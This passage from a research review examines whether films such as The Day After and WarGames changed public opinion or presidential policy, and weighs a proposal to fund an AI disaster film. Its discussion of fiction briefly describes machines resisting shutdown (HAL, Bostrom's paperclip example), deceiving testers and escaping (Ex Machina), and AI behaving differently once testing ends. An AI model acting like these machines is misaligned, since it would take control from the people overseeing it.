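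Most accounts give an audience of about 100 million, though one of the main studies reports "over 80 million". The film had a rating of 46, meaning that 46% of the nearly 84 million American homes with a television, or about 38.5 million, were tuned to it. An audience of 100 million would require 2.6 viewers in each of those homes, almost everybody in an average household at the time, while 80 million would require about 2.1. The lower figure seems more likely for people who watched the whole film, and the higher one may include those who saw only part of it.

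According to The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America*, White House officials spent more than a week reviewing advance tapes of the film and worked with ABC on a discussion to follow it. The discussion opened with Secretary of State George Shultz, who said that the film showed nuclear war was unacceptable, and that American policy had rested on this for decades. Henry Kissinger, Robert McNamara, Brent Scowcroft, Carl Sagan, the conservative writer William F. Buckley and the Holocaust survivor Elie Wiesel then debated nuclear policy and took questions from the studio audience. For viewers who kept watching, a survey the next morning would therefore have measured the combined effect of the film, the government's reply and the debate.

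### What the surveys found

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) found the least change. For *Before and after the day after*, usually cited under the name of another team member, William Adams, they ran random national telephone surveys on the night of the broadcast, shortly before it and again afterwards. They found that the film had not transformed views on defence, armaments and nuclear war. They also checked whether people had contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services or anti-nuclear groups, and concluded that the film had not started a new movement against nuclear weapons. Unexpectedly, Reagan gained support, which they call a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, the boost that leaders often get in a crisis.

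In *Fallout From The Day After*, the psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak (1989) found much more change. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and re-surveyed the same people afterwards. Nuclear war was now more on people's minds. They rated their own chances of surviving it lower, had less desire to survive it, and felt less able to help prevent it. Yet they were also more likely to say they intended to join anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. Many of the other changes also appeared among people who had not watched it.

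In a third study, published in the *Journal of Politics* in 1985, the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman found that less-educated viewers showed the biggest increases in worry and in time spent thinking about nuclear war. People who had read newspaper articles about the film or discussed it with others also thought about the subject more. After the broadcast, people were gloomier about shelters, food supplies, medical care and the chance of rebuilding the country, all of which the film had shown in detail. But Feldman and Sigelman did not find that the film had changed opinions on nuclear policy.

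*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, a 1986 review by the psychologist Susan Fiske, drew on dozens of studies of the film, many of them unpublished. More than a dozen of the papers she cites looked for changes in policy preferences from minutes to months after the broadcast, in samples ranging from a single class of students to national ones, and none found any. The evidence on feelings was patchier, but several researchers found that people were more worried, more depressed or more hopeless. Nearly everyone who measured salience found that it had gone up.

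After seeing a film about nuclear war, people thought about the subject more often for several weeks before the effect faded. The emotional effects lasted at least a couple of weeks.

Fiske also compares *The Day After* with *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, a documentary made from Japanese footage. Researchers studied its viewers in 1970 and found that they, too, had become more anxious and less keen to survive a nuclear war, without changing their policy preferences. Because the documentary was made in a different style and released with far less publicity, the shared pattern suggests that the results for *The Day After* weren't just a product of the unusual circumstances that November.

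### Why some researchers saw nothing and others a great deal

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers asked. Crossen and colleagues mostly asked what people thought the government should do, and the answers hardly changed. Schofield and Pavelchak asked how often people thought about nuclear war, how they felt about it and what they meant to do, and those answers did change. Schofield and Pavelchak themselves complained that reports of opinion polls had focused on government policy and so left the impression that nothing had changed.

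The timing of the first survey also affects which changes a study can detect. Newspapers had covered the controversy since at least October, so people had already heard a good deal about the film by the evening of 20 November. Any effect of that publicity was already in the "before" answers that Crossen and colleagues collected, and their comparison could only detect changes during that evening. Schofield and Pavelchak started two weeks earlier, so their comparison includes the final and most intense publicity but misses what came before. Both teams could be right about the period they measured.

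The publicity probably explains why non-viewers changed too. Fiske attributes the rise in salience to the "overall media hoopla" and not to the film itself. That seems right, but the publicity would not have happened without the film, so the small gap between viewers and non-viewers probably understates the film's influence.

However, the changes among non-viewers could have other causes. The Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva on 23 November, three days after the broadcast, because American missiles were arriving in West Germany. Anyone interviewed after that date had a new reason to think about nuclear war. Schofield and Pavelchak also interviewed the same people twice, and the long first interview may itself have made them think about nuclear war for the next two weeks. To rule this out, they needed a group interviewed only after the broadcast.

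Opinion polls that were not designed around the film provide a little more evidence. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, a master's thesis (Powell, 2023), collects polls from the 1980s, including a series for *Time* magazine on whether people worried about the possibility of nuclear war. The share who worried "a lot" was 51% in June 1983, 59% in late September and 60% in early December, so nearly all of the increase came before the film. The most likely cause is the Soviet Union's destruction of a Korean airliner on 1 September, which killed everyone on board. Powell suggests that by the autumn people may have been about as worried as they were going to get.

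The same thesis contains some evidence that nuclear war became more salient, although Powell doesn't make much of it. When pollsters asked people in 1983 to name the most important problem facing the country, an average of 9% gave an answer related to nuclear war. In a poll dated 8 December, 18% did, though 52% named an economic problem. The questions were not identical, and the collapse of the Geneva talks could account for some or all of the increase. But the increase is what we'd expect if the publicity had brought nuclear war to mind without making people more worried about it when asked.

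To explain why policy preferences stayed the same, Fiske points out that 77% of Americans already supported a mutual freeze, so the film had few people left to convert. This can't be the whole explanation, because opinion on defence spending was much more divided and didn't move either. She also notes that the film showed what nuclear war would be like but offered no view on how to prevent it. Hardly any Americans disputed that nuclear war would be horrible, and supporters of a freeze and of a strong deterrent each took the film as an argument for their own policy.

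A television news programme followed two families, and neither changed its mind. The Bartons, who supported a freeze, called the film a slap in the face to complacent people. The Levys, who supported deterrence, called it propaganda. Psychologists have found that when people dwell on an issue, their existing views tend to get stronger. Fiske thinks the film had this effect on most of its audience. The same effect might also explain Reagan's gain, though Shultz's appearance straight after the film is a simpler explanation. Crossen and colleagues could not separate the effect of the film from that of Shultz's appearance, because the survey was taken after both.

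### Intentions and actions

The increase in people's intention to act is the most encouraging result for campaigners, and some people did act. They phoned an anti-nuclear number or contacted Physicians for Social Responsibility, mainly to ask for information. Overpeck reports that ABC received about 1,000 calls, mostly in support of the film, and that White House staff needed a day to count the calls they received. Fiske, however, found no large surge of calls or letters to the White House, Congress or the networks. The two accounts are easier to reconcile given the size of the audience, because 1,000 calls to ABC is roughly one for every 80,000 viewers.

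The views of callers to the White House are harder to establish. The form staff used to log the calls survives in the Reagan Library's *Response to the Movie "The Day After"* (1983). It opens with a statement that nothing matters more to the president than preventing nuclear war, followed by a question about whether he is "on the right track" in trying to reduce the number of weapons. A caller who opposed Reagan's policy but wanted fewer weapons would have found it hard to say no. This was a public relations exercise, and its totals are not a reliable measure of opinion.

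The drop in people's sense that they could do anything about nuclear war may have limited what they did. In the studies Fiske reviewed, two things distinguished anti-nuclear activists from everyone else. They thought about nuclear war a great deal, and they believed that citizens could help to prevent it. *The Day After* seems to have given its audience more of the first and, in Schofield and Pavelchak's sample, less of the second. (Fiske's own summary says that the film had no real effect on people's sense of political efficacy, so the decrease is less certain than the rise in salience. Nobody appears to have found an increase.)

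The predicted panic didn't happen either. Counselling hotlines were mostly quiet. Some children were frightened or depressed, but one asked when the film was supposed to get scary. When some high-school students met six months later to discuss the film, one said it had influenced how they would vote that autumn, and another said his friends had thought it was a flop and soon got bored of talking about it.

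### Did the film change Reagan's policy?

The film may have changed Ronald Reagan's opinions about policy, even if it didn't change the public's. He watched it at Camp David in October 1983, about a month before the public did. Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) reports that he asked for the screening over his chief of staff's objections and wrote in his diary that the film was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". His tone towards Moscow softened over the next few years, and in December 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles.

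Some writers credit the film with helping to end the Cold War. David Craig, a television producer and academic, titled his book *Apocalypse Television: How "The Day After" Helped End the Cold War*. He told GBH, a public broadcaster in Boston, that according to historians the film led to a complete reversal in Reagan's rhetoric, tone and policy. In a CNN article, *How 'The Day After' brought Americans together*, Lowry writes that the film "almost surely" hastened the end of the Cold War.

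The diary is good evidence that the film upset Reagan, because he wrote it at the time, for himself, and had no reason to flatter ABC. But people who quote it often leave out his conclusion. Overpeck reports that Reagan resolved to do everything possible "to have a deterrent" and to make sure that there was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy. He went ahead with deploying new missiles in Europe that autumn, and he wanted faster research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan for a shield against missiles. Overpeck therefore finds no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy.

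Reagan's horror of nuclear war was also older than the film. He said in a radio address in April 1982 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and when he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in March 1983, he said he wanted to make nuclear weapons obsolete. Craig himself accepts that Reagan did not share his military's view that such a war could be won. If so, the film can't have given him the idea that it was unwinnable, though it may have made that conviction more vivid. His reaction looks like that of the rest of the audience, whose existing beliefs grew stronger.

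Several other events in the same few weeks could have had a similar effect. From 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Some Soviet commanders seem to have feared that it was cover for a real attack, although historians disagree about how close this came to disaster. Reports of the scare reached Reagan over the following months. On 18 November, two days before the broadcast, he attended a Pentagon briefing on the American plan for nuclear war and called the briefing "a most sobering experience". He wrote in his diary that day that the Soviets were so afraid of being attacked that somebody ought to reassure them.

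Reagan's speech of 16 January 1984, which called for dialogue with the Soviet Union, came after all of these events, so its date doesn't help us tell which of them led to it. He also had ordinary political reasons for giving it. He was about to run for re-election, his military build-up was well under way, and European allies were facing huge protests against the new missiles. The treaty came almost four years later, after Gorbachev had taken power and changed Soviet policy, and it is hard to see how the film could have been necessary for it.

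Reagan almost certainly did not send Meyer a telegram after the negotiations with Gorbachev saying that Meyer's film had played a part in them. Powell repeats the story from another book, and it is popular as evidence of the film's influence, but Meyer said in a 2010 interview that the telegram was a myth.

The historian Luc-André Brunet is more cautious in The Open University's *'Can anybody hear us?'* (2023). He calls the film one factor among many behind Reagan's change of approach and thinks it would be an exaggeration to say it altered the course of the Cold War. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. If the film did influence Reagan, it didn't do so through public opinion, because he saw it at a private screening before there was any public reaction.

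### Films about climate change

*The Day After Tomorrow*, a Hollywood disaster film, opened in May 2004. In the film, global warming shuts down an ocean current and brings on an ice age within days, far faster than any climate scientist thinks possible. The geographer Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed American adults after its release and published the results that year as *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow*. He estimated that about 10% of adults had seen it in a cinema. Of these, 83% said they were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of people who hadn't seen it. About half of the viewers said the film had made them more worried, 42% said it had made no difference, and 1% said they were less worried.

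The gap of 11 percentage points probably overestimates the film's effect, because viewers chose to watch it. Researchers can adjust for differences in age, education and politics, but not for unmeasured prior interest in the subject. Viewers also reported that they had become more worried, but people are not very good at judging what has changed their minds. Still, both findings suggest an effect in the same direction, and that effect is plausible.

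Leiserowitz also found that viewers were more willing to say they would cut their own emissions, gave climate policy higher priority, and were more inclined to vote for John Kerry than for George W. Bush. These were stated intentions, not votes. Nine in ten adults had not seen the film, and there was no sign that it had changed opinion in the country as a whole. The publicity reached more people than the film itself. Leiserowitz counted over ten times as much news coverage of the film as of the major 2001 United Nations report on climate science.

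For *Does Tomorrow Ever Come?* (2006), Thomas Lowe and other British researchers surveyed people about to see *The Day After Tomorrow* and people who had just seen it, and also held discussion groups. Those who had seen the film were more concerned about climate change and wanted to do something about it, but they didn't know what they could do. They also thought extreme events like those in the film were less likely than people who hadn't yet seen it did, and had difficulty telling the science from the invention. An exaggerated film can apparently make people more anxious about a danger and also more doubtful that the worst version of it will happen.

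*An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), Al Gore's documentary about global warming, is a useful contrast because it was meant to be accurate and told viewers how to reduce their emissions. In two studies, the psychologist Jessica Nolan (2010) found that people knew more about the causes of global warming after watching it, were more concerned, and were more willing to reduce their emissions. But when she followed up with participants a month later, their increased willingness had led to little action.

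In *The Al Gore Effect* (2011), the economist Grant Jacobsen measured the influence of *An Inconvenient Truth* through purchases of carbon offsets rather than questionnaires. Offsets are payments to projects that promise to cut emissions elsewhere on the buyer's behalf. Jacobsen compared American postal areas within ten miles of a place showing the film with areas further away. In the two months after the film's release, purchases in the nearby areas rose by 50% relative to the others.

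This is a clever way to measure behaviour. Jacobsen found that purchases in the two kinds of area followed similar patterns at other times, so the jump in those two months can't be explained by a permanent difference between them, such as distributors showing the film where people already cared about global warming. Local newspaper coverage of the film could still explain part of the jump. More importantly, very few people bought offsets, so a 50% increase was a small number of purchases.

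That may be why his result and Nolan's differ. A film that persuades one viewer in a thousand to buy an offset could have a large effect on a tiny market, but a researcher who follows up a few dozen viewers would see no effect. Jacobsen also found little evidence that people who bought offsets because of the film bought them again a year later.

The most widely watched recent film of this kind is *Don't Look Up* (2021), a satire in which two astronomers fail to get politicians and television hosts to take an approaching comet seriously. Its director, Adam McKay, meant the comet to stand for climate change. Netflix reported 152 million hours of viewing in one week, then a record for the company and equivalent to about 66 million complete viewings. These figures measure reach. The film's effect is much harder to isolate than that of Gore's documentary, because Netflix released it everywhere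 at once, leaving no distant areas to use for comparison. The allegory adds to the difficulty, because viewers have to decide for themselves which real danger the comet represents. In 2023, for instance, Max Tegmark wrote in *Time* that the story described the world's response to AI.

### The case for a blockbuster about AI

Some people worried about AI want to make a film about it like *The Day After*. The online post *Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster* argues that experts have failed to slow AI down, since no pause followed the open letter calling for one, and that essays about technical concepts will never persuade the public but fear might. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) The post calls for someone to fund a realistic film that opens in 2025, with unreliable chatbots, and builds up so slowly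 that humanity is destroyed only in the last few minutes. The film is meant to prompt protests, safety laws and international agreements, and the post cites the effects of earlier films in support.

| What the post claims | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| *The Day After* depressed Reagan so much that it contributed to his reversal on arms control | It did depress him. A contribution to the change in policy is possible, but he had several other reasons, and public pressure was not how it reached him |
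| *The Day After Tomorrow* raised people's perception of risk, their policy priorities and voting patterns | Viewers were more concerned and expressed different voting intentions, though part of the gap probably existed beforehand. Nobody has shown an effect on votes |
| *An Inconvenient Truth* made people more willing to cut emissions | This holds up, for viewers and in the short run. Action lagged behind, and the rise in offset purchases did not last |

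The post also credits *Slaughterbots*, a short film about armed drones, with leading to debates and then regulations. It acknowledges that the effect on behaviour fades unless the subject stays in the news. This matters because passing a law takes much longer than the few weeks for which *The Day After* kept people thinking about nuclear war.

A better argument for the film than the post's is that AI lacks salience, which is what films have most reliably increased. In 1983 most Americans already worried about nuclear war and supported a freeze, so a film that mainly raised salience had little to add. With AI, as the polls in the first section showed, many people say they are worried but few rank it among the most important problems. Campaigners could time a release for the weeks before a vote or a summit, when a short-lived increase in salience might be enough.

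The freeze campaign tried something similar. It had a simple demand with majority support, local groups across the country, discussion guides, hotlines and months to prepare, as well as a film that nearly half of the country's households watched on the same evening. Yet policy preferences did not measurably change. A film about AI would probably reach fewer people at once, since audiences are now scattered across streaming services. Only one American adult in ten went to see *The Day After Tomorrow*, even though it was a big commercial success.

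The proposed ending, in which the world ends in the last few minutes and nobody in the story could have prevented it, may also leave viewers thinking about AI and feeling that there is nothing they can do, much as Schofield and Pavelchak's respondents felt about nuclear war. One person who replied to the post suggested a story that replays the same years, with characters trying protest, technical research and politics until something looks promising. It would end in the middle of an international negotiation. Another wanted an ordinary person as the hero. These ideas fit better with what researchers learned about activists, but nobody has tested whether a hopeful ending would produce more action than a bleak one.

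Commenters pointed out that at least two films about AI escaping its makers' control were already in production, with well-known directors and actors attached. A donor who pays for a third should ask what it would add to these. Donors could also find out more cheaply before spending tens of millions of dollars, for instance by showing rough cuts to randomly chosen viewers and questioning them again two months later.

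Reagan's example suggests that showing a film privately to people in power would be less expensive, but campaigners couldn't control what those people concluded from it. Reagan watched a film by people who wanted to discredit his nuclear policy, was badly shaken, and decided that the country needed a deterrent and a missile shield. A president who watches a frightening film about AI might decide to slow its development or to make sure America builds it first.

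## What AI novels and films portray, and whether they change beliefs

Stories about dangerous AI are much older than the technology, and most people know several of them. Researchers have studied what the stories contain and, less often, what audiences take from them.

### How researchers analyse AI stories

To analyse stories, researchers choose a set of works and ask the same questions of each, such as whether the AI has a body, who controls it and whether it harms anyone. Ideally, two people code every work separately and then check how often they agree. The choice of works greatly affects the results. Box-office hits are a fair guide to what most people have seen, while a broad sample of science fiction includes many ideas that few people have come across.

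Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope that AI will let them live much longer but fear losing their identity in the process. They hope for a life without work but fear becoming redundant. They hope machines will gratify their desires but fear that people will stop needing each other. They hope AI will make them powerful and secure but fear that it will enslave or destroy them.

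In all four pairs, much depends on whether people stay in control. In a lecture, Dihal explained that the hopes and fears come together because a machine would need human-like qualities to do what we hope for, and these would also let it refuse. For example, a robot butler that can run a house without instructions has to make its own decisions, so it might decide to leave.

An analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles also found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI. The Royal Society notes that members of the public raised the same theme in its discussions about machine learning. People may have got the worry from films, or screenwriters and the public may have thought of it independently, since loss of control is an obvious worry with any powerful machine.

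The subtitle analysis came out of the AI narratives project, which the Society ran with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. The project relied mainly on the judgement of the more than 150 experts at its workshops and did not systematically review the research. The experts agreed that the best-known AI stories usually give machines bodies and depict futures that are either wonderful or terrible, and that the stories' creators and characters are not very diverse.

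Stories have given intelligent machines human bodies since at least the *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus has golden servants who look like young women. People tend to regard humans as the most intelligent animals, so they picture other intelligent beings in human form. Fictional machines also tend to do human jobs, such as C-3PO's work as a translator in *Star Wars*. Film-makers often exaggerate the machines' bodies, making them either muscular and aggressive or young and beautiful.

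There are exceptions. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops*, people worship a vast system that meets all their needs, until it breaks down. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, benevolent AIs called Minds run a whole civilisation. Both are closer in form than the Terminator to today's AI, which mostly runs in data centres, but neither is nearly as famous.

Writers choose extreme futures partly because a perfect world makes a dull story. The lack of diversity stems more from who gets training, money and access to large audiences. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the anthropologist Beth Singler said that most AI stories are "written for and by young, white men". These findings apply to the English-speaking West. Japanese fiction also gives its AIs bodies, but more often treats them as friends or tools than as servants, as in the comics about the friendly robot Astro Boy.

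### Four dangerous machines

Researchers who fear a loss of control mostly worry about a capable system whose makers specified its goal badly, not one that hates people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It uses up the world's resources, tries to stop anyone from switching it off because it can't make paperclips when it is off, and kills people because they are in the way.

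Four famous works come close to this idea in different degrees.

| Work | What the machines do | Why | Match with a mistaken goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.*, play by Karel Čapek, 1920 | Artificial workers kill every human except one builder | A scientist has given some of them human-like feelings, and they resent their masters | Poor |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey*, film, 1968 | HAL 9000, a spaceship's computer, kills four of the five crew | The astronauts plan to disconnect it, which it treats as a threat to the mission | Good |
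| *The Terminator*, film, 1984 | Skynet, a military computer network, starts a nuclear war and sends a robot back in time to kill the mother of its chief enemy | It has classed all people as a threat | Partial |
| *Ex Machina*, film, 2014 | Ava, a humanlike robot, charms the man testing her, escapes and leaves him locked in | She wants to get out | Partial, but good on deception |

Čapek's play introduced the word "robot", and the revolt in it is a workers' uprising. But earlier in the play, the danger comes from ordinary commerce. Factories replace their staff with robots, governments buy them as soldiers, and people stop having children. The company's managers see the trouble coming but carry on because orders keep arriving. Some researchers now fear something closer to this slow dependence than to the revolt.

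HAL is the best match of the four. It stays polite throughout and never seems angry. The film doesn't fully explain HAL's behaviour, but co-writer Arthur C. Clarke later explained in a sequel that HAL had been ordered both to give the crew accurate information and to hide the mission's purpose from them. HAL's makers caused this conflict by giving it both orders.

The defence system in *The Terminator* is supposed to find threats but ends up counting everybody as one, so it also has something like a mistaken goal. But the film covers this in a few lines of dialogue and spends most of its running time on an armed cyborg, which is what audiences remember.

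In *Ex Machina*, an inventor invites a young programmer to judge whether his AI, Ava, has a mind, while secretly testing whether she can manipulate the programmer into helping her escape. Safety researchers study a related problem, that an AI system may behave well during testing and differently afterwards. The Royal Society criticises the film because the inventor picks a judge who will be sexually attracted to Ava, which makes her intelligence depend on a man's reaction to her.

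### Does fiction mislead people about AI?

One complaint about AI fiction is that it draws attention to the wrong dangers. The Royal Society argues that worry about humanoid robots can distract from existing problems, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy, which are harder to turn into a gripping story. Governments might then regulate the wrong things or regulate too much. In the Cambridge article, Dihal found it "slightly terrifying" that a long US Navy report had referred to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Asimov invented these rules for his stories, and many of the plots are about how they go wrong. The reference shows that fiction gets into official documents, but not that the Navy relied on it.

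The other complaint is that films make serious warnings sound like fantasy. *Malevolent superintelligence?*, a column in City AM, dismisses the paperclip machine as "very early science fiction". It also says that Bostrom expects intelligent machines to be hostile, although the machine in his example has no feelings about people. The columnist seems to have misread a warning about a mistaken goal as one about a hostile robot, as critics of the films would predict.

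The same column compares the paperclip machine to *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a poem from 1797 in which an enchanted broom fetches water until the house floods, because the apprentice has forgotten the words to stop it. The broom has no malice, so it is a good illustration of what researchers have in mind. Yet the columnist used the resemblance as a reason not to worry, which suggests that a story or a warning can be ridiculed even when it gets the mechanism right. A commentator in The Wire, an Indian news site, similarly grouped talk of a machine takeover with *2001*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* and called it crude. However, both writers might have rejected the warnings even without the films.

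Defenders of frightening films think they help people picture a danger they would otherwise ignore. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work as film consultants, told MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity* that many of these scientists want to scare the public into supporting a cause. The virologist Ian Lipkin worked on *Contagion* to alert people to pandemics. Advisers on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two 1998 films about objects heading for Earth, wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" around the subject. Kirby says people took the threat more seriously afterwards and public hearings followed.

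The asteroid case is the defenders' best evidence, because the films apparently made a warning sound less like fantasy. But astronomers had watched fragments of a comet crash into Jupiter in 1994, so films were not the only reason to take the danger seriously. A collision is also much easier to film accurately than an AI pursuing a badly specified goal, which film-makers may end up portraying as a villain.

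Some scientists have tried to use AI films in the same way. In their 2014 article, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek used the release of *Transcendence*, a film in which a dying researcher uploads his mind to a computer, to argue that people should take AI more seriously. Participants in the Royal Society's workshop also recalled that fear of nuclear technology had helped make the people who worked on it careful about safety.

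Evidence of this kind can't settle the dispute. For example, people in focus groups have named films when they heard about a real AI incident, but the films could have either helped them understand it or made it seem less real. To find out, researchers would have to show some people a film, give everyone the same expert warning, and see which group took the warning more seriously.

### What surveys and experiments have found

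The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter came closest to testing this in a 2018 study, which they summarise on Good Authority, a political science website. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. At the time, supporters of these weapons were accusing campaigners for a ban of scaring the public with the phrase "killer robots".

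Young and Carpenter tested whether people's answers changed when the question used that phrase. They also gave everyone a list of hit films and series, several featuring killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half the sample got this list before the questions about weapons, so that films would be on their minds, and half got it afterwards.

Neither the phrase nor the order of the questions made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and more so if they had just been asked about films. This was true only of the keenest fans. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or military reasons.

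The link between watching and opposition could be due to self-selection, since people chose what to watch. The extra effect of asking about films first is harder to dismiss, because the researchers controlled the order of the questions. But that effect appeared only among the keenest fans, a small group in a sample of 1,000, so it may be due to chance.

The lack of any overall effect is good evidence that a scary label doesn't create opposition. Carpenter had reached the same conclusion in earlier work, in which support for a ban campaign did not depend on whether the question used its real name, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The name did seem to affect how the media covered the campaign, so it may have increased reach without increasing concern. (Whether a purpose-made campaign film such as *Slaughterbots* does more is a separate question.)

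The experiment is weaker evidence about the films themselves, because a reminder of *The Terminator* that lasts a few seconds is very different from watching it. Most people in both halves of the sample probably knew the Terminator already, so the experiment could not detect any wariness that such films had given them all.

Experiments with complete films are rarer. In one, psychologists showed some people a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a film without one, and questioned both groups twice. People who had seen the robot film had a clearer idea of what humanoid robots are. Those with a clearer idea tended to feel more connected to such robots, and those who felt more connected were more willing to accept them.

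The researchers controlled only the film, so the experiment shows only that the film made robots easier to understand. The later steps are correlations, and people who already liked robots may have scored higher on all of them. Still, the result fits badly with the idea that robot stories always frighten people. A film may make its audience more comfortable with a technology by making it familiar, though this presumably depends on how the robot in the film behaves.

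Surveys have also found that people who watch more science fiction have different attitudes to AI, biotechnology and gene editing, but these surveys have the same self-selection problem. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned people to watch a film about a runaway AI and asked them about AI risk several weeks later. Young and Carpenter's respondents also answered before ChatGPT existed. People who use a chatbot every day can judge AI from their own experience, so films may now matter less to them than they did in 2018.

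### Reagan and *WarGames*

People who believe AI films are influential often cite *WarGames* (1983). In the film, a teenager connects his computer to a military machine, thinking it belongs to a games company, and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The machine cannot tell the game from reality and tries to launch American missiles to win. The danger comes from a goal that nobody should have given the machine, rather than from malice, so it matches the researchers' worry at least as well as HAL does.

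MEL Magazine tells the usual story, drawn largely from a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan. Reagan watched WarGames, kept thinking about it, and described the plot to a room of officials and congressmen on 8 June 1983. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could really happen. A week later Vessey replied, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think." Fifteen months of memos and meetings followed, and in September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security.

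The White House's *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), an official log of his movements, confirms that Reagan and his wife watched *WarGames* at Camp David on Saturday 4 June. The screenwriter Lawrence Lasker arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan, who had known his parents for years, so the film did not reach the president through its popularity with the public.

The date of the conversation is less certain. The log lists a meeting with congressional leaders on 8 June, but Reagan (1983), in *Diary Entry*, described that day's meetings without mentioning the film. The earliest account, in the Los Angeles Times (1991), places the conversation at a meeting two days after the film and describes the guests as Democratic congressmen who had supported the MX missile in return for promises on arms control. The log lists no such meeting that day. On 7 June, however, Reagan met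 a "select group" of members of Congress to discuss arms control, which fits the newspaper's description better than either of the other dates.

Accounts differ even on who asked the famous question of whether it could really happen. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening, told MEL that Nancy Reagan asked it when the film ended. The president's doctor replied that it could, but he was referring to the scene in which the boy uses the ring-pull from a drinks can to get a free call from a payphone. The doctor said he had done this himself.

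The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), gives other reasons for the new policy, namely that telephone networks and computers were merging and that foreign governments were already exploiting them. The public version, which leaves out one passage, does not mention the film. The directive replaced a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications.

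The most useful document is the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), an early draft with a covering note dated 7 September 1983. A National Security Council staff member had set up a small working group to rewrite the 1977 directive, and the group first met on 29 August, twelve weeks after the screening. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had written the first draft. The official who wrote the note worried that this might give the NSA a bigger role, and remarked that including computers significantly changed the policy's scope.

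This timing fits the idea that Reagan's question started the process. So does the important addition to the policy, computers, which he is supposed to have asked about. But the 1977 policy was due for revision anyway because the technology had changed. That August, newspapers were also full of stories about the "414s", a group of Milwaukee teenagers who had broken into dozens of computer systems, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Even officials who had never heard of the film had good reason to add computers to the draft that month.

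The documents show that Reagan saw the film and that officials were rewriting the policy by the end of the summer. The account linking the two, in which Reagan asked a question and Vessey answered it, relies on later recollections. It may well be true, since Weinberg and Kaplan agree that Reagan brought the film up with congressmen. The film could plausibly have sped up or widened a policy that the government had other reasons to write.

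Weinberg wrote in The Washington Times (2018) that *WarGames* was the only film he knew to have affected Reagan's thinking in office. He meant Reagan's thinking about the danger of accidental nuclear war, not computer security, and he thought the film had reinforced Reagan's view rather than changed it. Reagan reacted in much the same way to *The Day After* that October.

The film's influence on Congress is easier to document than its influence on Reagan. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL that committees showed clips from it at hearings on the first federal anti-hacking laws, where it was described as a realistic picture of the threat. Legislators found the film useful for explaining hacking, though the clips may not have changed any votes. Willis Ware, a computer scientist who had warned the Defense Department about intruders for years, had advised the screenwriters, which may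 be why the film was realistic enough to use.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required companies to share safety test results for their most powerful models with the government. In *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*, an Associated Press story on the signing, Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David, according to his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, who watched it with him. In the film, a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew.

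Reed said that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned" about AI, the film would have given him plenty more to worry about. He was half joking, and his remark implies that Biden was worried before he saw it. Fortune (2023) nevertheless wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. The AV Club, an entertainment site, wrote that he had apparently started taking AI seriously after watching the film.

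The political scientist Daniel Drezner compared these headlines with the original report in *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*. Biden's cabinet had discussed AI at two meetings and his science advisers at two more, and he had questioned technology executives and campaigners over several months. Reed also told the reporters that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software copy a voice from three seconds of recording. Drezner thinks the fakes probably made more of an impression on Biden than the film did. The later articles he checked contained no new information about the order.

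The dates also make it less likely that the film prompted the executive order on AI. It opened in American cinemas on 12 July 2023, and on 21 July the White House announced that it was already developing the order. Unlike the *WarGames* story, this one doesn't include a question from the president that might have prompted officials to act. The only evidence for the film's influence is one remark by an aide who was promoting the order, and he didn't claim that the film had inspired it.

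## Case reports and audience counts for AI documentaries, books, online video and artworks

Nobody has surveyed the audiences of most recent films, books, videos and artworks about AI. Their makers and funders publish ticket sales, view counts, places on bestseller lists, press reviews, visitors' feedback forms and their own accounts of the projects.

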